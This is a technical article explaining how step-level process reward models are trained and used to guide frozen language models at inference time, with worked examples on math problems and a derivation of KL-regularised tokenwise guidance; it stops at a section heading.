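# Guiding Frozen Language Models at Inference Time with Step-Level Reward Models

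## Background: frozen models, reasoning steps and reward models

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model while it writes, without retraining it. A second model, called a reward model, scores the unfinished text, and the program that runs both models uses the score to decide what comes next. A step-level reward model scores a worked solution after each line of working. Most research on the method uses mathematics problems, largely because a program can check the final answer.

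### How a language model picks the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and everything generated so far (together, the *prefix*), the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(z \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{\ell_z/T}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\ell_{z'}/T}}$$

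Here ℓ_z is the logit of token z and T is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again. At T = 0 it always takes the token with the highest logit.

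Temperature matters for guidance because choosing among samples helps only if the samples differ. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) used a temperature of 0 when the model had one guess per problem and 0.7 when it had 100.

The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and fine-tuning adjusts further. When the weights are frozen, the same prefix always yields the same logits, and all the steering happens afterwards. A program can alter the probabilities, or sample several continuations and discard some. The literature calls the frozen model the base model or base policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions.

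Steering moves the output distribution away from the base model's, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one token, with π the guided distribution and π_base the original, it is

$$D = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero if guidance changes nothing, and about 0.37 nats if the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and guidance shifts the split to 0.9 and 0.1. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) use KL divergence over a whole response as a proxy for damage to the model's other abilities. They only compare results at values below 10, above which they expect significant overfitting to the reward.

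### Traces, steps and the models that score them

A reasoning trace is the chain of steps a model writes, up to and including its answer. The division into steps is a convention. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on its own line, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines.

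Consider a small problem. A bakery makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 40 rolls loose, packs the rest in bags of 4 and sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much do the bags bring in? Suppose the model's trace is:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. 72 − 40 = 32 rolls left.
3. 32 ÷ 4 = 6 bags.
4. 6 × 3 = 18 dollars.

The third step is wrong. There are 8 bags, and the answer is 24 dollars.

An *outcome reward model* gives the finished response a single score. A good one would return something like 0.03 here, but that score doesn't show where the error is. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step, and can do so before the solution is complete. It might return 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04 for the first three steps.

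The fourth step is hard to label because it multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, and counted that step and every later one as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues gave their model no labels past the first wrong step, so its training doesn't specify what it should return for step 4. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) noted that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step, and adopted the strict rule that every step after an error is also incorrect.

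*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plotted the scores from several models along reasoning traces that contain a mistake. In its two case studies, a PRM trained to rank steps against one another could still give high scores after a fatal error. A search steered only by the latest step's score could therefore continue along a solution that is already wrong.

Comparing whole solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. In the bakery example, the product is already down to 0.038 after the first three steps.

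The simplest use of either kind of reward model is *best-of-n*, which samples n complete responses, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. If the base model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, a perfect scorer would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that is right 30% of the time would reach 94% with eight samples. Learned scorers fall well short of that. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, at least one of the eight was right 74.7% of the time, which is the most a reward model could achieve by choosing among them. The most common answer, which can be found without a reward model, was right 66.2% of the time.

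### Correctness, value and progress

People use "step score" for three different quantities. *Correctness* is whether the step is right. *Value* is the expected final reward if a given model continues from the prefix. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, value is the chance that the final answer is right. *Progress* is the value after the step minus the value before it. In reinforcement learning, this is called the step's advantage.

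Suppose a small base model, given only the bakery problem, answers 24 dollars in 75% of its attempts. This figure and those below are made up for illustration.

| Step | Correct? | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 72 rolls | yes | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 2. 32 left | yes | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 3. 6 bags | no | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 4. 18 dollars | depends on the convention | 0.02 | −0.08 |

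The value after step 3 is low but not zero, because the model will occasionally correct the error by redoing the division. A stronger model might correct it most of the time, so for that model the value after the same wrong step would be high. A step's value and progress therefore depend partly on the model that completes the solution, while its correctness does not.

A step can also be correct without making progress, as when it restates the question. The first line of a valid but laborious method can even lower the value if the model tends to make mistakes in long calculations.

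Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, show that ranking steps by value can lead to different choices from ranking them by progress. In their example, a search compares steps from two partial solutions. The step from the first lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and the step from the second raises it by 0.20. The first partial solution started with such a high chance of success that its value is still higher after the bad step, so a search that ranks by value keeps the bad step and drops the good one. They argue for adding progress to the score and measuring it with a model other than the base model. This model must not be too strong, because if it can succeed from anywhere, its chance of success will barely change at any step.

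Researchers disagree about what a PRM should measure. Zhang and colleagues use the name only for models that judge correctness, and classify value models separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a PRM's step reward as the probability of a correct final answer, which is value. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, accepts both definitions and sorts PRMs by what their training labels mean. This is practical because the labels determine what the scores can be used for. Tokenwise guidance, as Mudgal and colleagues derive it, requires value under the base model, so a correctness score used there is a substitute for value.

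Whether the final answer is right may be a decent proxy for whether the steps are right on easy problems, though how far it falls short has to be measured. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models only on whether the final answer was right, and found that the models' predictions agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness than with the outcome labels. They caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

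### Two ways for a score to act

A score can enter decoding at the level of tokens or at the level of steps.

*Tokenwise guidance* changes the probability of each candidate next token. Suppose the base model has written "32 ÷ 4 =" and gives "6" a probability of 0.5 and "8" a probability of 0.4. The scorer rates the prefix with each candidate appended, and the program raises the probability of "8" and then samples as usual.

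*Blockwise selection* leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. For example, the program has the base model write four versions of the third line, scores them, and continues from the best one. Beam search and tree search extend this by keeping several partial solutions at once.

Tokenwise guidance can promote a token that the base model would rarely have sampled, whereas blockwise selection cannot avoid a mistake that appears in all four versions. But tokenwise guidance needs sensible scores for unfinished lines. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers to make a prediction after every token, which includes tokens in the middle of a line. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict only at the last token of a step, so it was never trained to score an unfinished line.

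### Why leave the model frozen

People who want to steer a model often cannot train it. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) steered a text generator using only its output logits. Selecting among whole steps requires even less access, just sampled text and a way to continue from a chosen prefix. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, Wu (2025) considers such methods particularly useful where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive.

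One scorer can also serve several models. Yang and Klein note that the generator can be swapped for any other that divides text into the same tokens, and Mudgal and colleagues found that the benefits of their scorer carried over to a base model it had not been trained with. Reusing a scorer calls for some caution, because the value of a prefix depends on the model that continues it. A scorer fitted to a weak model will tend to give too low a score to prefixes from which a strong model would recover.

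The third attraction is that the objective can change from one request to the next. Yang and Klein combine predictors for separate attributes by adding their log-probabilities, and an operator can adjust the strength of guidance without training anything. A fine-tuned model's objective is fixed during training, but the model needs less computation per request because it doesn't have to run a scorer or generate any samples that are later discarded.

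### Origins

The method draws on work in controlled text generation and mathematics. FUDGE, in 2021, trained classifiers to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would have some property, such as a formal tone. When completing rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, FUDGE satisfied the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned version of the base model and 0% for the base model itself. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, so the rules were somewhat narrow. The same year, Cobbe and colleagues used learned verifiers to pick the best of 100 solutions to arithmetic word problems, and found the gain roughly equal to that from a model 30 times larger. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision. When the two kinds of reward model reranked the same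 fine-tuned model's solutions, final-answer error was nearly equal, at 14.8% with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model. Reranking after every step instead of at the end raised final-answer error by one to two percentage points. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Their process reward model beat both an outcome model and majority voting on harder problems, and the gap widened with more samples. Later that year, Mudgal and colleagues combined tokenwise and blockwise control of a frozen model in a single framework, but they tested it on dialogue and response length, not mathematics.

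### The benchmarks

GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.

The MATH dataset is harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The language models tested in the paper solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems.

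MATH-500 is a random subset of the MATH test problems. Lightman and colleagues held it out for testing when they moved the other 4,500 problems into their training data.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) consists of two exams a year with 15 problems each. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, notes in its description of the 2025 edition that every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Answers can therefore be graded by exact comparison.

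These benchmarks are all now too easy for the leading models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (December 2025) reports a score of 100% on AIME 2025 without tools. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how their evaluation platform, MathArena, replaced its competition problems with questions from recent research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol now scores 80.6% on those questions. Experiments on guidance mostly use open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which still get many competition problems wrong, so the results concern how much a scorer helps a model that has room to improve. Small differences on AIME deserve little weight in any case, because there are only 30 problems a year and one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

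## Training a step-level reward model on reasoning traces

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers sample solutions to problems with known answers, split them into steps, label the steps and train the model to predict the labels. The type of label determines whether the trained model's score estimates a step's correctness, its value or the progress it makes.

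### Sampling and splitting the traces

The training traces should contain the kinds of mistakes the scorer will later evaluate, so developers sample them from models similar to the one they want to guide. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. After removing duplicates, the team had about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Zhang and colleagues sampled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems.

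Many randomly sampled solutions add little to a PRM's training because their mistakes are obvious. Lightman and colleagues were paying for human labels, so they prioritized solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these had to contain at least one mistake that the PRM had missed. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM in place of human annotators, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them uniformly.

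Line breaks or blank lines usually separate the steps in a mathematical solution. *Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (Miles, Toker et al., 2026) instead splits mathematical solutions into sentences and short programs into lines of code. Long traces from reasoning models are harder to divide because these models check their work, backtrack and start again. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) therefore labels every token instead of dividing the trace into steps.

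### Labels from people

For PRM800K, annotators read 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They stopped at the first mistake in each solution, which kept the work manageable. They used "neutral" for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea, so Lightman and colleagues could decide later whether to count such steps as good.

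A reward model trained on human labels for each reasoning step estimates whether people would judge a step correct. Skilled annotators are expensive, so most later work has looked for cheaper labels.

### Labels from rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the annotators with sampling. A second model, the completer, continues the solution N times from the end of each step, and a program checks the N final answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter completer and N = 8. If k of the completions are right, the step can receive either of two labels:

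$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \geq 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

If 3 of 8 rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. But eight rollouts give only a rough estimate. A step with a true success rate of 0.2 would produce exactly three successes about 15% of the time, and a step with a rate of 0.6 would do so about 12% of the time.

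The two labels also measure different things. On average the soft label equals the value v of the prefix under the completer. The hard label averages 1 − (1 − v)^8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. With the made-up values from the bakery problem, where the third step is wrong, the averages are:

| Step | Value | Average soft label | Average hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 72 rolls | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
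| 2. 32 left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3. 6 bags | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 4. 18 dollars | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The wrong third step would get a hard label of 1 more than half the time. Difficult problems produce the opposite error. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct prefix, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the correct step gets a 0.

Rollouts can also yield labels that come closer to measuring progress. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for writing software tests and labels each step by comparing its success rate with that of the prefix before it. For the first step, or after a prefix with no successful rollouts, it labels the step positive if at least half of the step's rollouts succeed. A manual check of 450 step labels led to 46 corrections, or about 10%.

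### Label noise and filtering by a judge

A third source of labels is a language model that judges each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from rollouts, a model judge and people, then tested them on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on solutions with and without errors.

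| Label source | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, despite having the fewest labels, and the worst at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 counts these solutions as successes, so a scorer that rejects them loses points. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, though, and none of the three scorers beat the 66.2% accuracy of choosing the most common answer.

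On olympiad problems, the rollout-trained PRM classified only 41.3% of sound solutions as sound, compared with 97.1% for the judge-trained PRM. This is consistent with the explanation of how rollouts mislabel correct steps.

The remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained. A PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Hard and soft labels performed about equally on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Requiring more than one successful rollout before labeling a step good made the results worse.

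The released 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 68.9% in best-of-8 selection, so step labels added little to choosing among finished solutions. They helped much more with locating errors, which ProcessBench tests and where the outcome model scored only 38.9.

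The source of the labels also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each one is the probability that a single step is correct. Scores from rollouts all estimate the same final outcome, so multiplying them counts the same risk repeatedly. In the bakery example, the first two values multiply to 0.72, although the chance of success after the second step is 0.90. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or minimum worked better with human or judge labels.

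Judges also make mistakes. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for models that search documents before answering, using QwQ-32B as the judge. In a sample of 50 traces, human reviewers agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels. An audit by frontier models measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a thought added useful information. The last figure is imprecise because reasoning steps made up only 10% of the audit.

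*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a stricter source of labels, a proof checker. It pairs each step of a written proof with a version in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, and labels the step by whether the Lean version passes. The noise in the labels then comes from the translation into Lean. In one example, the mathematics is sound, but the Lean line names a library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept, so the step counts as a misapplied theorem. The labels also treat any unjustified step as an error, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* says this difference probably explains most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but that explanation is untested.

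### The loss and the score

With labels in hand, training is a standard classification problem. For a solution with K labelled steps, let y_i be the label of step i and r_i the model's score, between 0 and 1. The binary cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more than confident correct scores do. When similar prefixes have different labels, the score that minimises the loss is the average of those labels. The last two columns of the bakery table therefore show what ideal scorers would learn from soft and hard labels, and learned scorers add calibration error to these values. Even an ideal scorer trained on hard labels would give about 0.98 to a step with a value of 0.375, so a program that needs the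 value should not treat that score as a 98% chance of success.

The model can output its score in several ways. Wang, Li and colleagues used two special tokens for "has potential" and "no potential" and trained the model to predict one of them after each step. This method requires no change to the network, and they used hard labels because those suit it well. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a number. They used cross-entropy for hard labels and mean squared error for soft ones, applying either loss only at the last token of each step.

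To score a finished trace, Miles and colleagues insert a marker token after every step and read a probability at each marker. Scoring all the steps takes one forward pass through the PRM instead of one per step. This works because the network's output at any position depends only on the text up to that position, so later steps cannot affect earlier scores.

### Training from final outcomes alone

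Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute when traces are long. At eight completions per step, a 200-step trace would need 1,600 completions. Training the Value-Guided Search model took only four completions per trace, started at random positions.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues began with 50,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, they sampled 14 traces from models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to get diverse prefixes. They cut each trace at four random points and had one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, write one completion from each cut, for a total of 56 completions per problem. They dropped the roughly 10% of problems for which all 56 failed, leaving about 2.5 million examples.

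Each completion belongs to one of three classes: wrong, right or unfinished at the length limit. Every token in the completion receives the class of its ending. With x the problem, y the prefix, z the completion and κ its class, the loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{h} \log f_\kappa(x, y, z_{:h})$$

Here z_{:h} is the first h tokens of the completion and f_κ is the probability that the scorer gives to class κ.

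A token in a correct line of algebra gets the label "wrong" if the completion later goes wrong, so any single label is an unreliable measure of its token's quality. The labels are still correct on average, because the rest of the completion is a random continuation from each token and therefore serves as a rollout from that point without extra sampling. Over many examples, the predicted probability of "right" approaches the chance that the 1.5-billion-parameter model will succeed from a given prefix.

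The resulting score is a value, and the scorer can give it at any token, even mid-line. Both properties suit tokenwise guidance, although Wang, Zhou and colleagues used the scorer to choose among blocks of text. The value is for the small model that wrote the completions, so the scorer may be too pessimistic when it guides a larger model.

### Learning a reward from expert demonstrations

All the automatic methods so far need a checkable answer or a capable judge. Some fields have only worked examples by experts. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such examples to infer a reward that is higher for the expert's behaviour than for other behaviour.

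*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies this to reasoning traces with a method called R-AIRL. A classifier trained to tell expert traces from the model's own would mostly learn the expert's writing style, so R-AIRL puts text from both sources in its positive and negative sets. The positive set contains expert traces and any model traces that reach the expert's answer. The negative set contains the other model traces and expert traces with inserted errors.

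The classifier outputs a probability D that a token belongs to the positive set, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). At D = 0.5 the reward is zero, and at D = 0.9 it is about 2.2. The classifier can be trained with labels at every token, every fifteenth token or only the last token. The method then alternates between updating the classifier and training the language model to increase its reward.

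The tests covered GSM8K, medical questions and MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions dominated by science. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions and the program returned the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and labelling interval. The largest gain, 17.4 percentage points, came from a model that solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems after unstable training with labels at every token. When the same model was trained with labels at the last token only, choosing by reward raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.8%.

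In those 27 tests the language model had trained on the reward, so they provide little evidence about guiding a frozen model. In a second experiment, closer to that setting, Fanconi and colleagues used reward models built on two other language models to rerank solutions from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only learned to imitate the demonstrations. All 18 combinations improved, by 1.9 to 13.0 points. Reranking by reward worked best with few samples, while a majority vote weighted by reward was the best method with more samples.

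The rewards also helped to locate errors. When one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution was changed, the reward fell most sharply within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% expected by chance. Natural mistakes may be harder to find, because these errors were artificial and R-AIRL's training had also included corrupted traces.

### Linking step scores to the final answer

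A PRM that judges each step separately doesn't directly estimate whether the whole solution will succeed. *Linking Process to Outcome* proposes Conditional Reward Modeling, which builds the link into the score. The model predicts h(t), the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step t, given that it was still sound before. The probability that it is still sound after step t is then

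$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big)$$

If h is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.90 for the first three bakery steps, S falls from 0.98 to 0.95 and then to 0.095. S(T), the value after the last step T, is the predicted probability that the answer is right.

The loss has three terms. For solutions with a right answer, training minimises −log S(T), which pushes every h down. For solutions with a wrong answer, it minimises −log(1 − S(T)), which raises the probability of an error at some step. Wrong answers also have a second term, −log[h(z)(1 − h(1))⋯(1 − h(z − 1))], which raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step z. The labels came from the Math-Shepherd dataset.

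The term that locates the error was essential. Without it, best-of-n accuracy on MATH-500 with a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 47.0% at 8 samples to 38.2% at 128. Using the term on 10% of the available data raised accuracy at 128 samples to 47.6%, and using it on all the data raised accuracy to 56.6%, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. The leading models of 2026 have largely solved MATH-500, but much better selection was possible for the small model, since at least one of its 128 samples was correct for 90.2% of the problems.

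Conditional Reward Modeling had a larger advantage over the ordinary PRM when the scores guided a search. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a budget of 100 samples, beam search on MATH-500 reached 64.1% with Conditional Reward Modeling and 60.1% with the ordinary PRM. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about 1.5 points, and a PRM trained to rank steps did slightly better than both.

Before the last step, S(t) overstates the chance of success because it doesn't account for possible mistakes in later steps. It also can never rise, which suits short solutions in which an error is fatal, but not reasoning models that notice and correct their mistakes.

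### Scoring a step with its continuation

Some steps make sense only in light of later ones, such as a tentative assumption that the solution later tests and rejects. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a PRM that judges each step using the whole solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps. For each step, it writes a short analysis of whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later ones use it sensibly, whether it helps solve the problem and whether it is valid in itself. The analysis ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

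Training had two stages. First, a 235-billion-parameter teacher inserted errors into correct solutions and wrote analyses for the smaller model to imitate. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for correct verdicts on difficult cases from PRM800K. The solutions in that dataset stop at the first error, so the teacher wrote the missing endings, and the developers kept only those with a wrong final answer.

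The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Much of that score depends on the continuation. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 72.3. Removing the continuation lowered this to 56.3, and removing the earlier verdicts instead lowered it to 61.1.

In best-of-8 selection, the solutions are already finished, so including their continuations increased token use by only 15.9%. During a step-by-step search, the continuation doesn't exist yet, so the base model must complete every candidate step before GPRM can score it. With eight candidates per step, this raised token use by 71.7% and the time per problem by 42.4%. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.6% to 55.0%. GPRM is impractical for tokenwise guidance because the base model would have to generate a completion for every candidate token.

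### Reading the frozen model's hidden states

The scorers above take text as input, so they must process every solution a second time. But the base model already computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, for each token it generates. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) feeds these states to a scorer with only about 2 million parameters.

The scorer takes the base model's final-layer state at the end of each step, passes the sequence through a two-layer network, averages the results and outputs one number for the solution. Training used 64 sampled solutions per problem, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. For each pair of a right solution with score s_i and a wrong one with score s_j, the loss is

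$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

This trains the scorer to rank the right solution higher, but its scores can't be interpreted as probabilities or compared across different problems.

Li and Zhu tested the scorer on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In best-of-8 selection, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text scorer in 15 of 16 settings. On GSM8K, it came close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B while using roughly one hundred-thousandth of the computation per solution. The larger PRM remained better on harder problems, especially those from AIME.

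The advantage appears to come from the hidden states. On GSM8K with the smallest base model, a text scorer of similar size reached 82.2%, and a version of HSRM given only the hidden state at the end of the solution reached 86.1%. Adding the states from earlier steps raised this by 0.2 points, within the variation between training runs.

HSRM needs access to the base model's internals, and a scorer trained on one model's states cannot be used directly on another. The scorer also learned to rank finished solutions, so it has not yet been shown to work on unfinished ones. Results with Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model deliberates at length before answering, suggest that this could be difficult. With the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the scorer ranked a right solution above a wrong one 88% of the time when it used only the states from the final answer, but 67% of the time when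 it also used those from the deliberation. Li and Zhu suggest that states during deliberation reflect hypotheses that the model later abandons.

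## Changing next-token probabilities with a reward score

Tokenwise guidance needs a score for each candidate token and a rule for combining that score with the base model's probability. The standard rule, from Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.), shifts probability towards tokens with a high value, while a penalty on KL divergence keeps the resulting distribution close to the base model's.

### Deriving the rule

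Let p(z) be the base model's probability for token z after the current prefix. Let V(z) be the value of the prefix with z appended, meaning the expected final reward if the base model writes the rest unaided, and let V₀ be the value of the prefix as it stands. For a single token, Mudgal and colleagues look for the distribution π that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \lambda\Big[\sum_z \pi(z)V(z) - V_0\Big] - \sum_z \pi(z)\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{p(z)}$$

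The bracketed term is the advantage, the average gain in expected reward from drawing this token from π instead of p. The last sum is the KL divergence. The guidance strength λ is the number of nats of divergence that offset one unit of expected reward.

The solution takes two lines of algebra. Define Z as the sum of p(z)e^{λV(z)} over all tokens, and let q(z) = p(z)e^{λV(z)}/Z. Substituting q into the objective gives

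$$J(\pi) = \ln Z - \lambda V_0 - D(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

where D is the KL divergence of π from q. Only D depends on π, and it is zero when π equals q and positive otherwise. The best distribution is therefore q itself:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}}{Z}$$

In practice, the program adds λV(z) to the logit of each token and applies the softmax as usual.

Suppose three tokens could come next, and λ is 2:

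| Token | Base probability | Value | p(z)e^{2V(z)} | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.895 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.217 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.11 |

Token B becomes more likely than A. If the base model writes everything after this token, the expected reward rises from 0.38 to 0.49. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 0.11 nats. With λ = 0 the base probabilities would not change, and with λ = 10 token B would have a probability of 0.94.

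Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences between the values matter. Since all the candidates here share the same prefix, V₀ is the same for each, and scoring tokens by progress (V(z) − V₀) gives the same probabilities as scoring them by value. The choice matters in a search that compares steps from different prefixes.

### Two ways to learn the values

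A trained scorer has to estimate V, and Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train it. The first, which they adapt from FUDGE, is regression on final rewards. The base model writes a response, the reward model gives it a reward r, and the loss compares r with the scorer's output V_θ after every token:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(y_{\leq t}) - r\big)^2$$

Here y_{≤t} is the response up to token t. Like the outcome labels for Value-Guided Search, each target is noisy but correct on average, provided the base model generates the training responses.

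The second method, CD-Q, relies on a Bellman equation, which requires the value of a prefix to equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the example above, that average is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the scorer returned 0.50 for the prefix, training would move its output towards 0.38. At the end of a response, the target is the actual reward, and repeated updates carry the reward back to earlier tokens. The other targets come from the scorer's own outputs, so training holds them fixed while it adjusts the prediction. CD-Q can learn from responses that the base model didn't write, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities at every training prefix.

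In a dialogue test, scorers from both methods were given two finished responses and picked the one people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal. Using these scorers to guide generation token by token did little to make responses more helpful or harmless.

### Sampling only successful responses

When answers are simply right or wrong, a natural goal is to sample from the base model's correct responses and discard the rest. Let v(z) be the probability of success after token z. Bayes' rule gives the probability of z among successful responses:

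$$P(z \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(z)\,v(z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,v(z')}$$

Yang and Klein built FUDGE on this rule. For the three tokens above, the products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.05, so the probabilities are about 0.32, 0.55 and 0.13. If the values were exact and the program applied the rule at every token, every response would be correct, because a token that makes success impossible has v = 0 and never appears. The base model had a 0.38 chance of success from this prefix, so the total divergence over the rest of the response would be ln(1/0.38), or 0.97 nats.

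The two rules treat small values very differently. If one token has a 0.02 chance of success and another has 0.01, multiplying by v doubles the first token's weight relative to the second, while multiplying by e^{2v} raises it by only 2%. The exponential rule with λ = 2 therefore provides little guidance on problems that the base model rarely solves. However, it is less sensitive to scoring errors. A good token that wrongly gets a value of zero has no probability under Bayes' rule but keeps some under the exponential rule. Neither rule prevents errors from building up over a long response.

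### One token or the whole response

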